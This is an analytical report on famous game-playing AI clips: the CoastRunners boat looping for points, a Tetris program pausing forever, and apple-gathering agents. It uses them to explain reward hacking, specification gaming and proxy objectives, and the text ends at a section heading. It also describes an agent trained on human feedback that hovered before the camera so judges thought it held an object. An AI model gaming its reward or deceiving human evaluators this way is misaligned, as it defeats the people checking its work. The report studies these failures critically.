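# Game-playing AI clips as evidence in public arguments about AI risk

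## The clips and the terms needed to read them

Game-playing clips are short recordings of computer programs playing video games. For more than a decade, writers and speakers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used a handful of them to show how a program can score well while doing something its makers did not want. In this report, "clip" also covers the still picture and short story that often replace the recording in print. A retelling is any later account by someone who did not run the experiment. People disagree about how much they can learn about the risks of more capable systems from a toy boat or a game of falling blocks.

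Three clips come up often. The oldest, by the programmer Tom Murphy VII, dates from 1 April 2013. Murphy (2013) reported in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* that his program stacked the pieces in Nintendo's Tetris badly, paused the game just before the next piece would have ended it, and left it paused.

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, the laboratory that later made ChatGPT, published the boat clip in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* on 21 December 2016. It shows a speedboat in the racing game CoastRunners circling in a lagoon and hitting the same three targets over and over. The boat outscores human players without finishing the race.

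The apple clip came out on 2 February 2017 with *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), which describes work at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Two programs collect apples in a small grid world. Each can fire a beam that removes the other player for a while, and they fire it more often when apples are scarce.

The boat clip has stayed in use for an especially long time. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) has students discuss its lessons for self-driving cars and robots, and Clark (2025) returned to it in a speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, almost nine years after the original post.

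### Arguments about machines nobody had built

Before 2020, most arguments that AI could be dangerous concerned systems that did not yet exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky reasoned about machines smarter than humans, but had no real examples to show listeners who doubted them. Many researchers doubted the reasoning or thought it premature. *Transcript* (Conn, 2016) records a conversation between Conn, Amodei and the risk researcher Seth Baum. In it, Conn described watching four White House symposia on AI that summer and hearing speakers repeatedly insist that talks should keep to short-term issues. She also recalled that Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, had likened worry about long-term AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars.

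Amodei took a position between the two camps. He told Baum that he found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking, but that researchers who wanted to know how machine learning goes wrong should, for now, stick to the kinds of system people had already built. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) had made the same case that June in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, arguing that talk of superintelligent agents could become needlessly speculative and that ordinary machine learning already had the problems worth studying. Their running example, however, was an imaginary robot that tidies an office. They noted that work on the problem had been mostly theoretical and asked for experiments that would deliberately produce it. The boat clip, which showed a real program misbehaving, appeared six months later in a post that referred readers back to the paper.

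Only the boat clip began as a warning, though. Murphy wanted to play old Nintendo games automatically, and Leibo and his colleagues wanted to know when cooperation breaks down. Other people turned their recordings into arguments about AI risk.

### Learning from reward

The boat and the apple players learned by reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Murphy explained in the abstract of a talk that his software instead deduces what "winning" is from a human's play, then searches for button presses that "win" the most.

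In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that chooses actions in an environment. The word doesn't imply that the program has beliefs or wishes. The environment is what the agent observes and acts on, such as a game or a living room. Reward is a number that the training process uses to make some actions more likely than others. A policy is the rule, usually learned, that the agent uses to pick an action in each situation.

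As a hypothetical example, a company builds a cleaning robot with a scale under its dust bin. Each gram that enters the bin counts as one point of reward. The agent is the robot's control program, the environment is the flat, and the actions are driving, turning, sucking and opening the bin. At the start of training, the policy is close to random.

How does reward change it? Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, the technical paper behind the apple clip, used a standard method. A neural network stores an estimate, written $Q(s,a)$, of how much reward will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. Training nudges that estimate after the fact:

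$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward from the action, $s'$ is the situation it led to, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The factor $\gamma$ makes later reward count for less. Leibo and colleagues set it at 0.99 per step, so a point a hundred steps away is worth about 37 per cent of a point now. The bracket is the difference between the new estimate of the action's worth and the old one.

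Suppose that the robot, moving at random, opens its bin over a clean floor and 40 grams of dust fall out. Opening the bin earns no reward. Sucking up the heap earns 40, and after some practice the estimate for sucking with a heap in front settles near 40. The next time the robot opens the bin, the formula adds part of that value to the estimate for opening it. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, that estimate rises from 0 to 0.1 × 0.99 × 40, or 3.96. With repetition it approaches 39.6, then goes higher once the estimates include the chance to repeat the cycle. Although no engineer wrote any code about tipping out dust, the action gains value because it lets the robot earn the reward for sucking the dust up.

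The robot could stumble on this only because training includes random moves. In the apple experiment the agents at first acted entirely at random, and the share of random actions then fell steadily to one in ten; the rest of the time they took whichever action had the highest estimate. Playing is different. Once training is over, engineers can fix the policy and let it run, with no further corrections. Most clips show a short stretch of play and leave out the training, which for the apple agents meant many thousands of games. The viewer sees a finished routine, and it looks far more deliberate than the fumbling that produced it. (Leibo and colleagues also released a video of the behaviour changing as learning went on.)

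Goal attribution means explaining a program's behaviour by what it wants, feels or intends, such as saying that the robot wants dust or wants reward. The robot's training method does not by itself justify this kind of explanation. If the scale is removed after training, the robot will go on tipping and sucking as before, provided that its policy never used the scale's reading as an input.

Specialists disagree about how far this point goes. In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning typically involves creating "a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal". *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, an essay by a researcher trained in the field, quotes the passage and calls it nonsense. A clip cannot settle the disagreement, because a policy that represents reward and pursues it can produce the same thirty seconds of video as one that only repeats behavior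 that reward strengthened in the past.

### Proxy, specification gaming, misalignment

The company wanted clean floors, but it measured the grams of dust in the robot's bin because a scale is cheap and cleanliness is hard to quantify. The weight of the dust is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what the designer wants. Proxies are common in machine learning, and many of them work. This one works in a flat where the robot can only drive and vacuum, because more dust in the bin then means less on the floor.

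Problems start when training pushes hard to raise the score. Say the flat produces 40 grams of dust a day. A robot that cleans properly earns 40 points. A robot that tips out its bin and vacuums the dust up again every ten minutes earns 1,920 points in an eight-hour shift but leaves the floor no cleaner. Amodei and colleagues described a similar case in their paper, a robot that makes messes in order to earn reward for cleaning them. They also described a robot that is rewarded for using bleach and might pour it down the drain. They linked the bleach case to Goodhart's law, a rule from economics that a measure stops being a good one when people turn it into a target.

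Tipping out the bin is an example of specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". It is also called reward hacking, the term Amodei and colleagues used.

The definition of specification gaming depends on what the designers intended, which a recording does not show. Krakovna and colleagues write that if the point of an exercise is to find out whether a learning algorithm can get a high score, a loophole is as good a route as any, and finding one is a good sign. They put the surprising solutions that designers dislike on the same spectrum as the ones designers admire, such as the 37th move by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol, and they concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds apart.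 To judge whether a clip shows specification gaming, a viewer therefore has to find out what the experimenters wanted. This is easy for the boat, because OpenAI said it had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. The apple agents are a more doubtful case, because their designers set out to see whether conflict would arise.

Misalignment, the wider term, means a mismatch between what a system does or aims at and what its designers or users intend. A faulty objective is one cause, but a robot can also go wrong with a good objective. Suppose the company rewards the robot for clean floors, measured properly, but trains it only in flats where the dust lies along the walls. The robot may learn to follow walls, and it will then miss dust in the middle of a room. Koch, Langosco and colleagues studied this second kind of failure, where the learned behaviour departs from a correct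 objective, and they treated the boat as the standard example of a badly specified reward. It is therefore accurate to call the boat an example of "AI misalignment", but the term also covers failures of the second kind, which the boat does not show.

### Three uses of a clip

Suppose the company posts a video in which the robot drives to the middle of the rug, opens its bin, sucks up the heap, and opens its bin again.

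Used as an illustration, the video can show a newcomer in half a minute that more grams need not mean more cleanliness. It hardly matters for this purpose whether the video is genuine. A cartoon would serve, and Amodei and colleagues made the same point with an imaginary office robot. Koch and colleagues also treated the boat as an illustration when they wrote that it had "highlighted" the problem of specifying rewards. They hoped their own toy demonstrations would do the same for a different problem, and they left the question of which failures are likely in the real world to further work in more realistic settings.

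A clip used as an existence proof has to meet a higher standard. An existence proof is a single case showing that something can happen, but not how often it does. The video has to be real, and several facts it doesn't show have to be true: the robot was rewarded by the gram, the company wanted clean floors, and nobody programmed the tipping by hand. If so, one robot is enough to refute the claim that a machine rewarded by the gram will simply clean. The technical paper *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* opens with a claim that one true case is enough to prove, that optimising a proxy "can lead to unintended outcomes", and gives the boat as its first example.

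The same video doesn't show how often such things happen. It would look the same whether the company trained a thousand robots and filmed the only one that tipped out its bin, or trained ten and all ten did it. People also rarely film the robots that clean the floor as intended. The video doesn't show what next year's model will do either. Pointing a camera at the floor might stop the trick, but a more capable robot might find a trick that the camera misses.

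Published accounts have moved easily from the modest uses to this ambitious one. OpenAI called the boat harmless and amusing, and in the same sentence raised the general issue that it is "often" difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what one wants an agent to do. That may well be true, but one boat cannot show how often it happens, so the claim must rest on the writers' wider experience. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the boat as an incident and classes its timing as "post-deployment", although the agent only played a game in a research experiment. Anyone who tallies the entries therefore counts it along with failures in products that people use.

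Amodei and colleagues argued that reward hacking may be "a deep and general problem" because examples had appeared across unrelated fields. By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had about 60 examples and called such behaviour common. With that many cases from different tasks and laboratories, it is hard to blame one careless designer or one odd game. But the collection doesn't show how often reward hacking happens, because it leaves out the training runs where it didn't occur.

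Krakovna and colleagues had a better argument than the count for the claim about future systems. A very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss, so a small error in the objective can matter more as algorithms improve. This mechanism is plausible, but a clip of one agent cannot test it. A test would need to train weaker and stronger agents on the same faulty objective and count every run, including the unremarkable ones.

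## The boat that circled for points

The boat experiment came out of OpenAI's trials of Universe in late 2016, and was not an attempt to count how often agents game their objectives. Universe was new software that let a program use a computer much as a person does, by looking at the pixels on the screen and sending key presses and mouse movements. According to the launch post of 5 December, OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), the software included a thousand small browser games for researchers, a hundred of which came with a reward. One of the games OpenAI trained agents on was CoastRunners, a speedboat race.

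Human players understand the aim of CoastRunners as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, they earn points by hitting targets along the route and earn nothing directly for getting round the course. OpenAI assumed that high scores would go with fast finishes and included the game in an internal benchmark of how well reinforcement learning systems could race.

The agent scored points without finishing the race by staying in an isolated lagoon, where three targets reappeared some time after a boat had knocked them over. It steered in a large circle, timed to reach each target just as the target reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its score was still on average 20 per cent higher than human players' scores and, according to OpenAI, higher than anyone could reach by completing the course in the normal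 way.

Seven months later, Amodei told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that hitting the targets also gives the boat a burst of turbo, so it gains speed as well as points. He called the looping "the correct solution" because it is how a player gets the most points, which is true whether or not the boat in any sense wanted them. He was struck by how hard it is to look at a reward and predict the behavior that will earn the most of it.

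### Racing against looping, in invented numbers

OpenAI published no point values, so every figure in this example is invented. Suppose a full race takes 100 seconds and passes 25 evenly spaced targets worth 10 points each. A boat that finishes the race earns 250 points, or 2.5 a second, and the game ends when it crosses the line. The lagoon is 20 seconds from the start. A boat circling there hits three targets every 10 seconds, earning 3 points a second.

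If play stops after 100 seconds, a boat that turns into the lagoon collects 50 points on the way there and 240 from eight circles. Its total is 290, 40 more than the racing boat's.

A bonus for finishing can make racing the better policy, but the bonus needed depends on the time limit. Here, it must exceed 40 points. If play can last 200 seconds, the racing boat still finishes at 100 seconds with 250 points, while the looping boat reaches 590, so the bonus must exceed 340. Each additional second raises the requirement by three points, so with no time limit, no bonus is large enough.

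Discounting changes the sums. Let $B$ be the bonus, $T$ the time limit in seconds and $\gamma$ the discount factor per second. If the points arrive evenly, the two policies are worth

$$G_{\text{race}} = \sum_{t=0}^{99} 2.5\,\gamma^{t} + \gamma^{99}B, \qquad G_{\text{loop}} = \sum_{t=0}^{19} 2.5\,\gamma^{t} + \sum_{t=20}^{T-1} 3\,\gamma^{t}.$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and a limit of 100 seconds, racing is worth 158.5 points before the bonus and looping is worth 181.1. The gap has shrunk from 40 points to 22.6. But the bonus comes at the end, where discounting reduces it most, so it now has to exceed 61 points instead of 40 for racing to be worth more.

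| Time limit | Bonus must exceed (no discounting) | Bonus must exceed (γ = 0.99 per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 40 | 61 |
| 200 seconds | 340 | 249 |
| none | no bonus is enough | 358 |

Discounting does cap the bonus needed when play has no limit, since circles in the distant future are worth almost nothing. But it can also make a finishing bonus nearly useless, because agents usually discount per action and act several times a second. OpenAI ran some of its Universe agents at five frames a second, explaining that the algorithms of the day struggled with dependencies over many steps. At five actions a second, the finish line is 400 actions from the mouth of the lagoon. With a discount of 0.99 per action, a point earned at the finish is worth less than 2 per cent of its undiscounted value when the boat is at the mouth. In the 100-second game, the bonus would then have to exceed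 500 points to make up a shortfall of 40.

Even a huge bonus for finishing the race won't change the behavior of an agent that never finishes during training, because its estimates can only reflect rewards it has received.

Moving the targets could work as well as changing the points. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) raises the question of whether the boat would have circled forever if the course had been laid out slightly differently or had no lagoon. In the invented game, racing would outscore looping in a 100-second game if the three targets took 15 seconds to reappear. Looping would then earn 2 points a second and 210 in total, against 250 for racing, with no bonus and every target still worth 10 points. In a 200-second game, looping would again score higher, by 410 to 250. An engineer who read only the scoring rule could not tell which of these games was safe to train on.

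### What OpenAI did not publish

The short post on CoastRunners omits most of what a technical paper would report, including the learning algorithm, the length of training, the number of runs and any raw scores. OpenAI also did not say how many people played, how good they were, or whether anyone had asked them to play for points. If they were trying to win the race, the 20 per cent figure compares the agent with people who weren't trying to get a high score.

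OpenAI also did not report whether the agent ever finished the race. It might have finished many times during training and then switched to circling in the lagoon because that scored more points. Or it might have found the lagoon early and seen little of the rest of the course. The clip would look the same either way. If looping outscores any normal race, more exploration would not have prevented the problem, but the first history would be much better evidence that training had compared the two policies.

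In the launch post for Universe, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning had worked on several racing games after "standard tricks such as reward normalization", meaning that the engineers rescaled the rewards. The Universe README directs newcomers to a starter agent that uses an algorithm called A3C, in which several copies of an agent play at once and pool what they learn. The boat may have learned this way, but this is a guess, because neither document mentions CoastRunners.

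The boat may have first learned to race by imitating people, then switched from racing to circling in the lagoon. Clark explained in *Building Better AI with Kongregate Games* that OpenAI initially trained its Universe agents to imitate recordings of human players, because an agent pressing keys at random may take very long to reach its first reward. If the boat was trained this way, that would make a stronger story than the one OpenAI told, but nothing in the published record supports or excludes it.

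Repeating the experiment would be difficult. OpenAI released the code that runs beside the agent but not the source code for the part that runs the games, and it later deprecated Universe in favour of another library, Retro. Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI was already moving away from Universe in July 2017 because the games ran out of step with the learning algorithm, which caused a lot of trouble. No one seems to have published a rerun on the original game.

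The closest thing to a replication is a toy version in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments that Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built at DeepMind. They cited OpenAI's post as the source of the problem they called reward gaming. Each environment has a reward that the agent receives and a second score, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers want. In Boat Race, the agent moves around a small square track with four arrows. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), which reuses the environment, gives the values as a loss of 1 point for each step and a gain of 3 for entering an arrow square in the arrow's direction. An agent can collect the 3 points repeatedly by stepping on and off a single arrow, while its hidden score stays at zero.

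Both learning algorithms tested in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, A2C and Rainbow, earned high reward in Boat Race but did badly on the hidden score. So the problem is not limited to one game or to the algorithm OpenAI used. Leike and his colleagues, however, designed Boat Race to expose this problem, and they wrote that algorithms with no means of dealing with it should be expected to fail.

The toy version also gives an agent less incentive to misbehave than CoastRunners did. A lap of the toy track takes eight steps and crosses four arrows, for a net gain of 4 points. Stepping on and off one arrow four times also takes eight steps and gains 4 points. The visible reward therefore gives an agent no reason to prefer either policy, whereas in CoastRunners looping scored higher than racing. The toy result shows that training can settle on useless behavior when proper behavior would have scored just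 as well, but it does not reproduce OpenAI's CoastRunners result.

### Two accounts of the reward

OpenAI described the reward as the game's own score. In DeepMind's April 2020 post, Krakovna and colleagues wrote instead that the agent "was given a shaping reward for hitting green blocks" along the track, and that this changed the best policy from racing to circling.

A shaping reward is an extra reward that engineers add to make a task easier to learn. If a boat earned points only at the finish, an agent moving at random might never get any, so an engineer might add a few points for each marker it passes. Krakovna and her colleagues warned that such additions can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means that the extra reward depends on the change in some measure of progress. For example, a boat might gain a point for each metre it moves forward along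 the course and lose a point for each metre it slips back. Leaving discounting aside, the points from any circle that returns to its starting point then add up to zero, so circling in the lagoon earns no extra reward.

The earlier evidence favours OpenAI's version. Universe used a neural network to read the score off the screen and passed it to the agent as its reward. Amodei told Wiblin that hitting targets was the only way to get points, and that "you can't change this because it's the way the game is programmed". *AI Finds A Way* describes the in-game score as the standard reward at the time, although it wrongly groups CoastRunners with the Atari games in another research collection. DeepMind's post gives OpenAI's post as its source for the clip, and OpenAI's post contains nothing about an added reward.

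On a charitable reading of the DeepMind version, Krakovna and her colleagues were describing the part the targets played in training. The makers of CoastRunners presumably put targets along the route to draw players round it, and a shaping reward guides an agent in much the same way. Still, most readers of the DeepMind sentence will picture an OpenAI engineer deciding to reward the boat for hitting blocks.

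The source of the reward matters for deciding who made the mistake. If OpenAI's engineers had added a shaping reward, they would have designed it badly, and they could have used existing theory to design a better one. But by OpenAI's own account, they designed no reward for this game and used its score instead. The game's makers did nothing wrong in devising that score to entertain human players, who know what a race is for. OpenAI's engineers assumed without checking that a high score would require finishing the race.

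Amodei's remark that the scoring can't be changed is true of the game, but it understates OpenAI's responsibility, because the laboratory chose to use the score as the reward. The score was a convenient proxy, like the scale under the robot's dust bin. In the launch post, OpenAI explained that browser games store their measures of success in too many different ways for Universe to read them from memory, whereas many games display a score. Measuring progress round the course would have required extra work for CoastRunners alone, in a project meant to cover thousands of games.

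### The remedies OpenAI proposed

OpenAI called the boat's behavior "harmless and amusing" and acknowledged that imperfect proxies often work well and only sometimes lead to unwanted or dangerous actions. It suggested designing rewards more carefully and pursuing three lines of research.

One suggested fix was to have the agent learn from human demonstrations. An agent that imitates people needs no score, and since nearly all people try to complete the course, the agent would too. This works only if the agent is trained by imitation alone. OpenAI trained some Universe agents by imitation first and then switched to reinforcement learning on the given reward. A boat agent trained that way would again be rewarded for circling in the lagoon.

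Another was transfer from other games. An agent trained on many racing games might infer a "common sense" reward that favours finishing, however the new game is scored. OpenAI itself noted that if driving off the road carries only a small penalty in every training game, the agent may treat it as minor in a new setting where the stakes are higher. A reward inferred by a neural network might also have regions of high value that correspond to no sensible goal.

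The remaining suggestion was human feedback, and OpenAI thought that a very small amount of it might have stopped the boat from circling. Six months later, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) announced an algorithm, developed with DeepMind's safety team, that infers what people want from their choices between two behaviors. As Amodei described the procedure to Wiblin, the agent begins by acting at random, and from time to time a person watches two short videos of its behavior and picks the better one. A neural network learns to predict those choices, and its predictions become the agent's reward. As the agent improves, the person compares new videos, and the network's estimate of what the person wants becomes more precise. Most people would presumably choose a video of a boat halfway round the course over one of a boat on fire in a lagoon.

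The method needed little human effort. An Atari game took about 10 million steps to learn but only a few thousand human judgments, and a simulated robot learned a backflip from about half an hour of clicking. Amodei said that the method by no means solved all safety problems, and mentioned that systems might learn to trick the people judging them. One agent in the 2017 work did this. It was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to the human judge to be holding it. Krakovna and colleagues retold the example in 2020.

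Human feedback is an attempt to estimate the kind of score that is hidden from the agent in Boat Race. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, agents behaved well when they trained directly on that score, but designers cannot do this outside a toy world. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses Boat Race to test agents built on language models, with the same loophole and the same difficulty of matching the reward to what the designer wants.

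## The program that paused Tetris

Unlike OpenAI, which chose the reward for its boat, Tom Murphy VII left that step to a program called learnfun, which inferred what counted as progress from a short recording of him playing a Nintendo game. A second program, playfun, then searched for button presses that produced more of it. Murphy tuned the pair on Super Mario Bros. and ran them with the same settings on six other games, including Tetris. He reported every game he had tried, so he did not select the Tetris pause from a larger set, though he described only one run of it. In *Learnfun and Playfun*, the abstract of a later talk, he wrote that the method worked on dozens of games without modification and that some of the results were "hilariously bad".

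Murphy published the work at SIGBOVIK, an April Fools' Day joke conference at Carnegie Mellon University, where he had earned his doctorate. SIGBOVIK (2013) had invited papers on "Eschatological Computing" and "Artificial Stupidity", and *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2013* (Association for Computational Heresy, 2013) also contains a paper on detecting ghosts. Murphy wrote in his introduction that "This work is 100% real", since a reader might well suspect a prank, and he released the source code and videos of the results. Vice's *This Computer Program Can Teach Itself to Beat Super Mario Bros* repeated the assurance, and its reporter had found no one who claimed otherwise.

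### Numbers that go up

The Nintendo Entertainment System (NES) has 2,048 bytes of general working memory, and each byte holds a whole number from 0 to 255. With so little room, NES games usually keep each important fact, such as the number of lives or the current level, at a fixed place in memory. Learnfun reads only these bytes, not the picture or sound, and is built on the assumption that winning always means some number goes up.

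The trouble is that useful numbers also go down in normal play. Levels in Super Mario Bros. have two-part names, and after World 1-4 comes World 2-1, so the second number drops from 4 to 1 just as the player makes progress. Murphy's solution was lexicographic ordering, the rule that puts words in order in a dictionary: compare the first items, and look at the second only if the first are equal. For a world $w$ and a level $\ell$,

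$$\langle w_1,\ell_1\rangle < \langle w_2,\ell_2\rangle \quad\text{if}\quad w_1 < w_2,\ \text{ or }\ w_1 = w_2 \text{ and } \ell_1 < \ell_2.$$

This rule correctly puts 1-4 before 2-1. It also works for scores too large for one byte, and it can string together unrelated bytes, such as the world, the number of lives and part of the score.

Learnfun builds these lists of bytes by itself. It starts with an empty list and adds one memory location at a time. A location qualifies if, whenever the locations already on the list stay the same from one snapshot to the next, it never falls, and if it rises at least once. When several locations qualify, learnfun picks one at random. When none does, the list is complete. Here is an invented recording with three snapshots and four bytes:

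| Snapshot | World | Level | Coins | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 12 | 40 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 90 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 140 |

If learnfun picks the world number first, that number rises from snapshot 2 to snapshot 3 but is the same in snapshots 1 and 2, which leaves a tie for another byte to break. The level rises between snapshots 1 and 2, so it can join the list, but the coin count falls, so it can't. The resulting list, ⟨world, level⟩, is a sensible description of progress. But learnfun could just as easily pick the clock first. The clock rises at every step and leaves no ties, so the list ends there, and a player makes progress by that list whenever time passes.

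Learnfun repeats the procedure many times. It makes fifty lists from the whole recording, three from each tenth of it, and more from snapshots spaced 100, 250 and 1,000 frames apart (the console draws about 60 frames a second). Because some of the lists are poor, each one gets a weight. Learnfun sorts all the distinct values a list took during the recording, ranks them from 0 upwards, and computes

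$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{rank of last value} - \text{rank of first value}}{\text{number of distinct values}},$$

replacing any negative result with zero. Murphy wanted this to favour lists that climb steadily from the start of the recording to the end.

In Murphy's 4,000-frame recording of Super Mario Bros., a clock that rose steadily without repeating a value would get a weight of 3,999/4,000, just short of the maximum of 1. A list that rose only once would get 1/2. Murphy saw smooth slopes in his plots for Mario during the changes between levels, when the player's buttons have no effect. He attributed the slopes to timers that counted up every frame.

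Learnfun also copies how the human presses the buttons. It cuts the recorded presses into ten-frame chunks, each a sixth of a second long, and counts how often each chunk occurs. Murphy called these chunks motifs.

### Searching through futures

Playfun runs the game in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. The same button presses from the same starting point always give the same result, and the emulator can save its state and return to it. Returning to a saved state is the "time travel" in the paper's full title.

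Murphy first had the program try all 256 combinations of the eight buttons at every frame and keep the best one. Mario did no more than twitch in place, because a single press rarely changes much by the next frame. Trying motifs instead worked better, but Mario still walked into situations he couldn't escape, such as falling into a pit, where the mistake happens before the fall begins.

The finished version looks further ahead. It keeps forty "futures", which are button sequences built from motifs and lasting 50 to 800 frames, or up to about thirteen seconds. In each round, playfun takes the first ten frames of every future as a possible next move. It plays one of these moves in the emulator, plays out each of the forty futures after it, and compares the memory at the end of each with the memory at the start. Then it goes back to the saved state and tries the next move. With forty moves and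 forty futures, playfun simulates about 1,600 endings per round.

Playfun commits to the ten frames with the best score, which depends on the futures where the listed numbers went up. It then drops the five worst futures, replaces seven more with altered copies of the best one, and starts the next round. It occasionally revisits a stretch it has already played and swaps in a better version if it finds one. Producing sixteen seconds of play took about an hour on Murphy's desktop computer.

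The recordings show only the moves that playfun kept. Playfun simulated what the ghosts would do before choosing each move, so in the Pac-Man video, Pac-Man looks fearless as he runs straight at ghosts that turn away just in time.

Clocks also caused trouble during development. Murphy sometimes found that all forty futures had come to consist of pressing no buttons. Waiting improved some of the numbers, because games keep frame counters and a cursor that marks the current place in the music. He capped how common any one motif could become and always kept some futures random, but the clocks remained in the lists.

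### The Tetris run

Playfun took several seconds to start Tetris because it kept entering the menu and going back to the title screen. Murphy called its placement of pieces "worse than random". He suspected the scoring was the cause, since Nintendo's Tetris gives a few points for every piece placed, and a program that looks only seconds ahead gains by stacking pieces as soon as possible instead of packing them into lines. As the screen filled up, the play became slightly more like real Tetris, probably because some of the futures it simulated now reached the end of the game. Playfun never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused and did not resume.

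Murphy commented, "Truly, the only winning move is not to play", borrowing from the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a military computer reaches that conclusion about nuclear war. The joke suits the frozen, nearly full screen, but it suggests that playfun had some idea of winning and losing at Tetris.

The program learned to press start, the button that pauses Tetris, from Murphy's own recording. He had to press it to get through the menus, which took up the first fifth of the recording, and learnfun copied those presses into the motifs along with his other inputs.

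The reason pausing scored well is less certain. Murphy explained it only for another game, Bubble Bobble, writing that paused states "probably look like modest progress" because bytes such as the music cursor keep advancing. Applying this to Tetris is an inference, though a good one, because the programs and settings were the same. Murphy's plot of the lists learned from Tetris also shows what he took to be frame counters, rising smoothly through the entire recording. The paper contains no check that these counters keep running when a player pauses Tetris.

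An example with invented numbers shows why playfun might pause just before losing but not at the start. Suppose learnfun made only two lists for Tetris, one that starts with the score and has a weight of 0.5, and one that starts with a clock and has a weight of 0.9. Suppose also that playfun adds the weight of a list that rises and subtracts the weight of a list that falls. While there is room on the screen, playing on raises both lists, for a total of 1.4, and pausing raises only the clock list, for a total of 0.9, so playfun keeps playing. When the next piece will end the game and reset the score, the total for playing on drops to 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4. The total for pausing is still 0.9, so playfun pauses.

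If the clock stopped during a pause, pausing would earn nothing, and playfun would play on and lose. Murphy's actual scoring rule is more complicated, but it never gives a move less than zero, so a pause in which no number rose could tie with a losing move but never beat it. This is another reason to think that some number in the game's memory kept rising during the pause.

Pausing does not improve the position, because when the game resumes, the same piece is about to land on the same stack. Every later search starts from that position, and staying paused remains the best move as long as the search finds no way to resume without losing.

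### Waiting for a way out in Bubble Bobble

Bubble Bobble is the more informative case because the pause ended in that game. The player controls Bub, a small dinosaur who traps monsters in bubbles and pops them. A player has to press start twice to begin, so the motifs again included the start button. Playfun did surprisingly well, reaching level 5 when Murphy's own recording had stopped at the beginning of level 4.

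When Bub was on his last life and monsters were closing in, Playfun paused the game for about a thousand frames, roughly seventeen seconds on screen. Then it resumed and killed three monsters in quick succession.

During the pause, the search kept running while the monsters stood still. A thousand frames gave playfun a hundred rounds of search. In each round it replaced or altered about a dozen futures, producing about 1,200 new or changed sequences for the same dangerous moment. Eventually it found one with a larger predicted gain than the modest gain from waiting, and took it. A commenter in *NES-game playing AI*, a 2013 thread on the forum LessWrong, drew the same contrast with Tetris, where the program was trapped.

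Playfun did not pause to gain time to search. Its score depends only on the bytes in the game's memory, so a move cannot score higher for allowing more search. The extra search was a lucky by-product of a pause made for other reasons, most likely the advancing music cursor. Murphy came close to saying that playfun paused in order to think when he wrote that the pausing "suggests that it knows all the futures are bad". This is partly right, since playfun does calculate how each future turns out.

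Playfun had to commit to ten frames of play in every round, even when all its options were poor, and it could avoid this only by pausing. Murphy suggested letting the program skip a turn. He also considered banning the start button, which would have prevented both pauses, but he disliked the idea of a special rule for one button.

### No order to survive

Retellings of the Tetris story often add an instruction not to lose, and in Cracked's *Tetris* the program concludes that it should give up. Murphy gave it no such instruction. In his other results, playfun did little to stay alive when survival made no difference to its objective. Mario finished World 1-2 and then jumped into the first small pit of World 1-3. Murphy explained that lives were not part of the objective and that going back one screen lowered it only slightly. Bub threw away his early lives because dying moved him quickly to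 the corner of the screen, and he became careful only on his last life, presumably because losing it would end the game and reset its memory. Pac-Man ran into the ghosts with 13 dots left, when he was too far from them to reach any in the futures playfun simulated.

In *Bot that plays NES games by making numbers go higher*, on the TASVideos forum, Patashu compared Murphy's system with BisqBot, an earlier program that played Super Mario Bros. BisqBot's programmer had to tell it that moving right, collecting power-ups and taking warp pipes were good and that dying was bad. Patashu considered Murphy's system new because nobody had to tell it anything like this.

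Playfun also did not learn from earlier defeats, since it does not use reinforcement learning. Its only learning during play is to use a motif more often within a single run if the numbers seem to be rising, and less often if they seem to be falling. Its only Tetris data beforehand was one short recording of Murphy playing. It avoided the end of the game because it had just simulated that ending.

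So the clip is weak evidence about systems that learn by trial and error, and no evidence that programs acquire a wish to survive. It is better evidence about learning from people. OpenAI later suggested using human demonstrations to keep its boat on the course, and Murphy's system relied on a human demonstration for both its objective and its button presses. Both uses probably contributed to the pause. Murphy pressed start to begin the game, and playfun used the same button to pause it. From Murphy's play, learnfun could not distinguish numbers that rose because he was playing well from numbers that would have risen anyway as time passed.

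Patashu suggested that playfun could detect which numbers rise no matter what happens and gradually give them less weight. He then pointed out a problem with his own idea. A counter that otherwise always rises might stop while the character is dying, which would make it one of the most useful numbers in memory at that moment. learnfun can't detect this if the recording contains few or no deaths.

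Longer recordings of good play would not help either, because the clock rises in all of them. Murphy thought a recording of the player dying would help for several reasons. One advantage is that it would help identify numbers that rise just as fast when the player is losing, and are therefore poor measures of winning. He decided against it because he wanted to keep the learning step as simple as possible.

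## The apple-gathering agents and the reports that they turned aggressive

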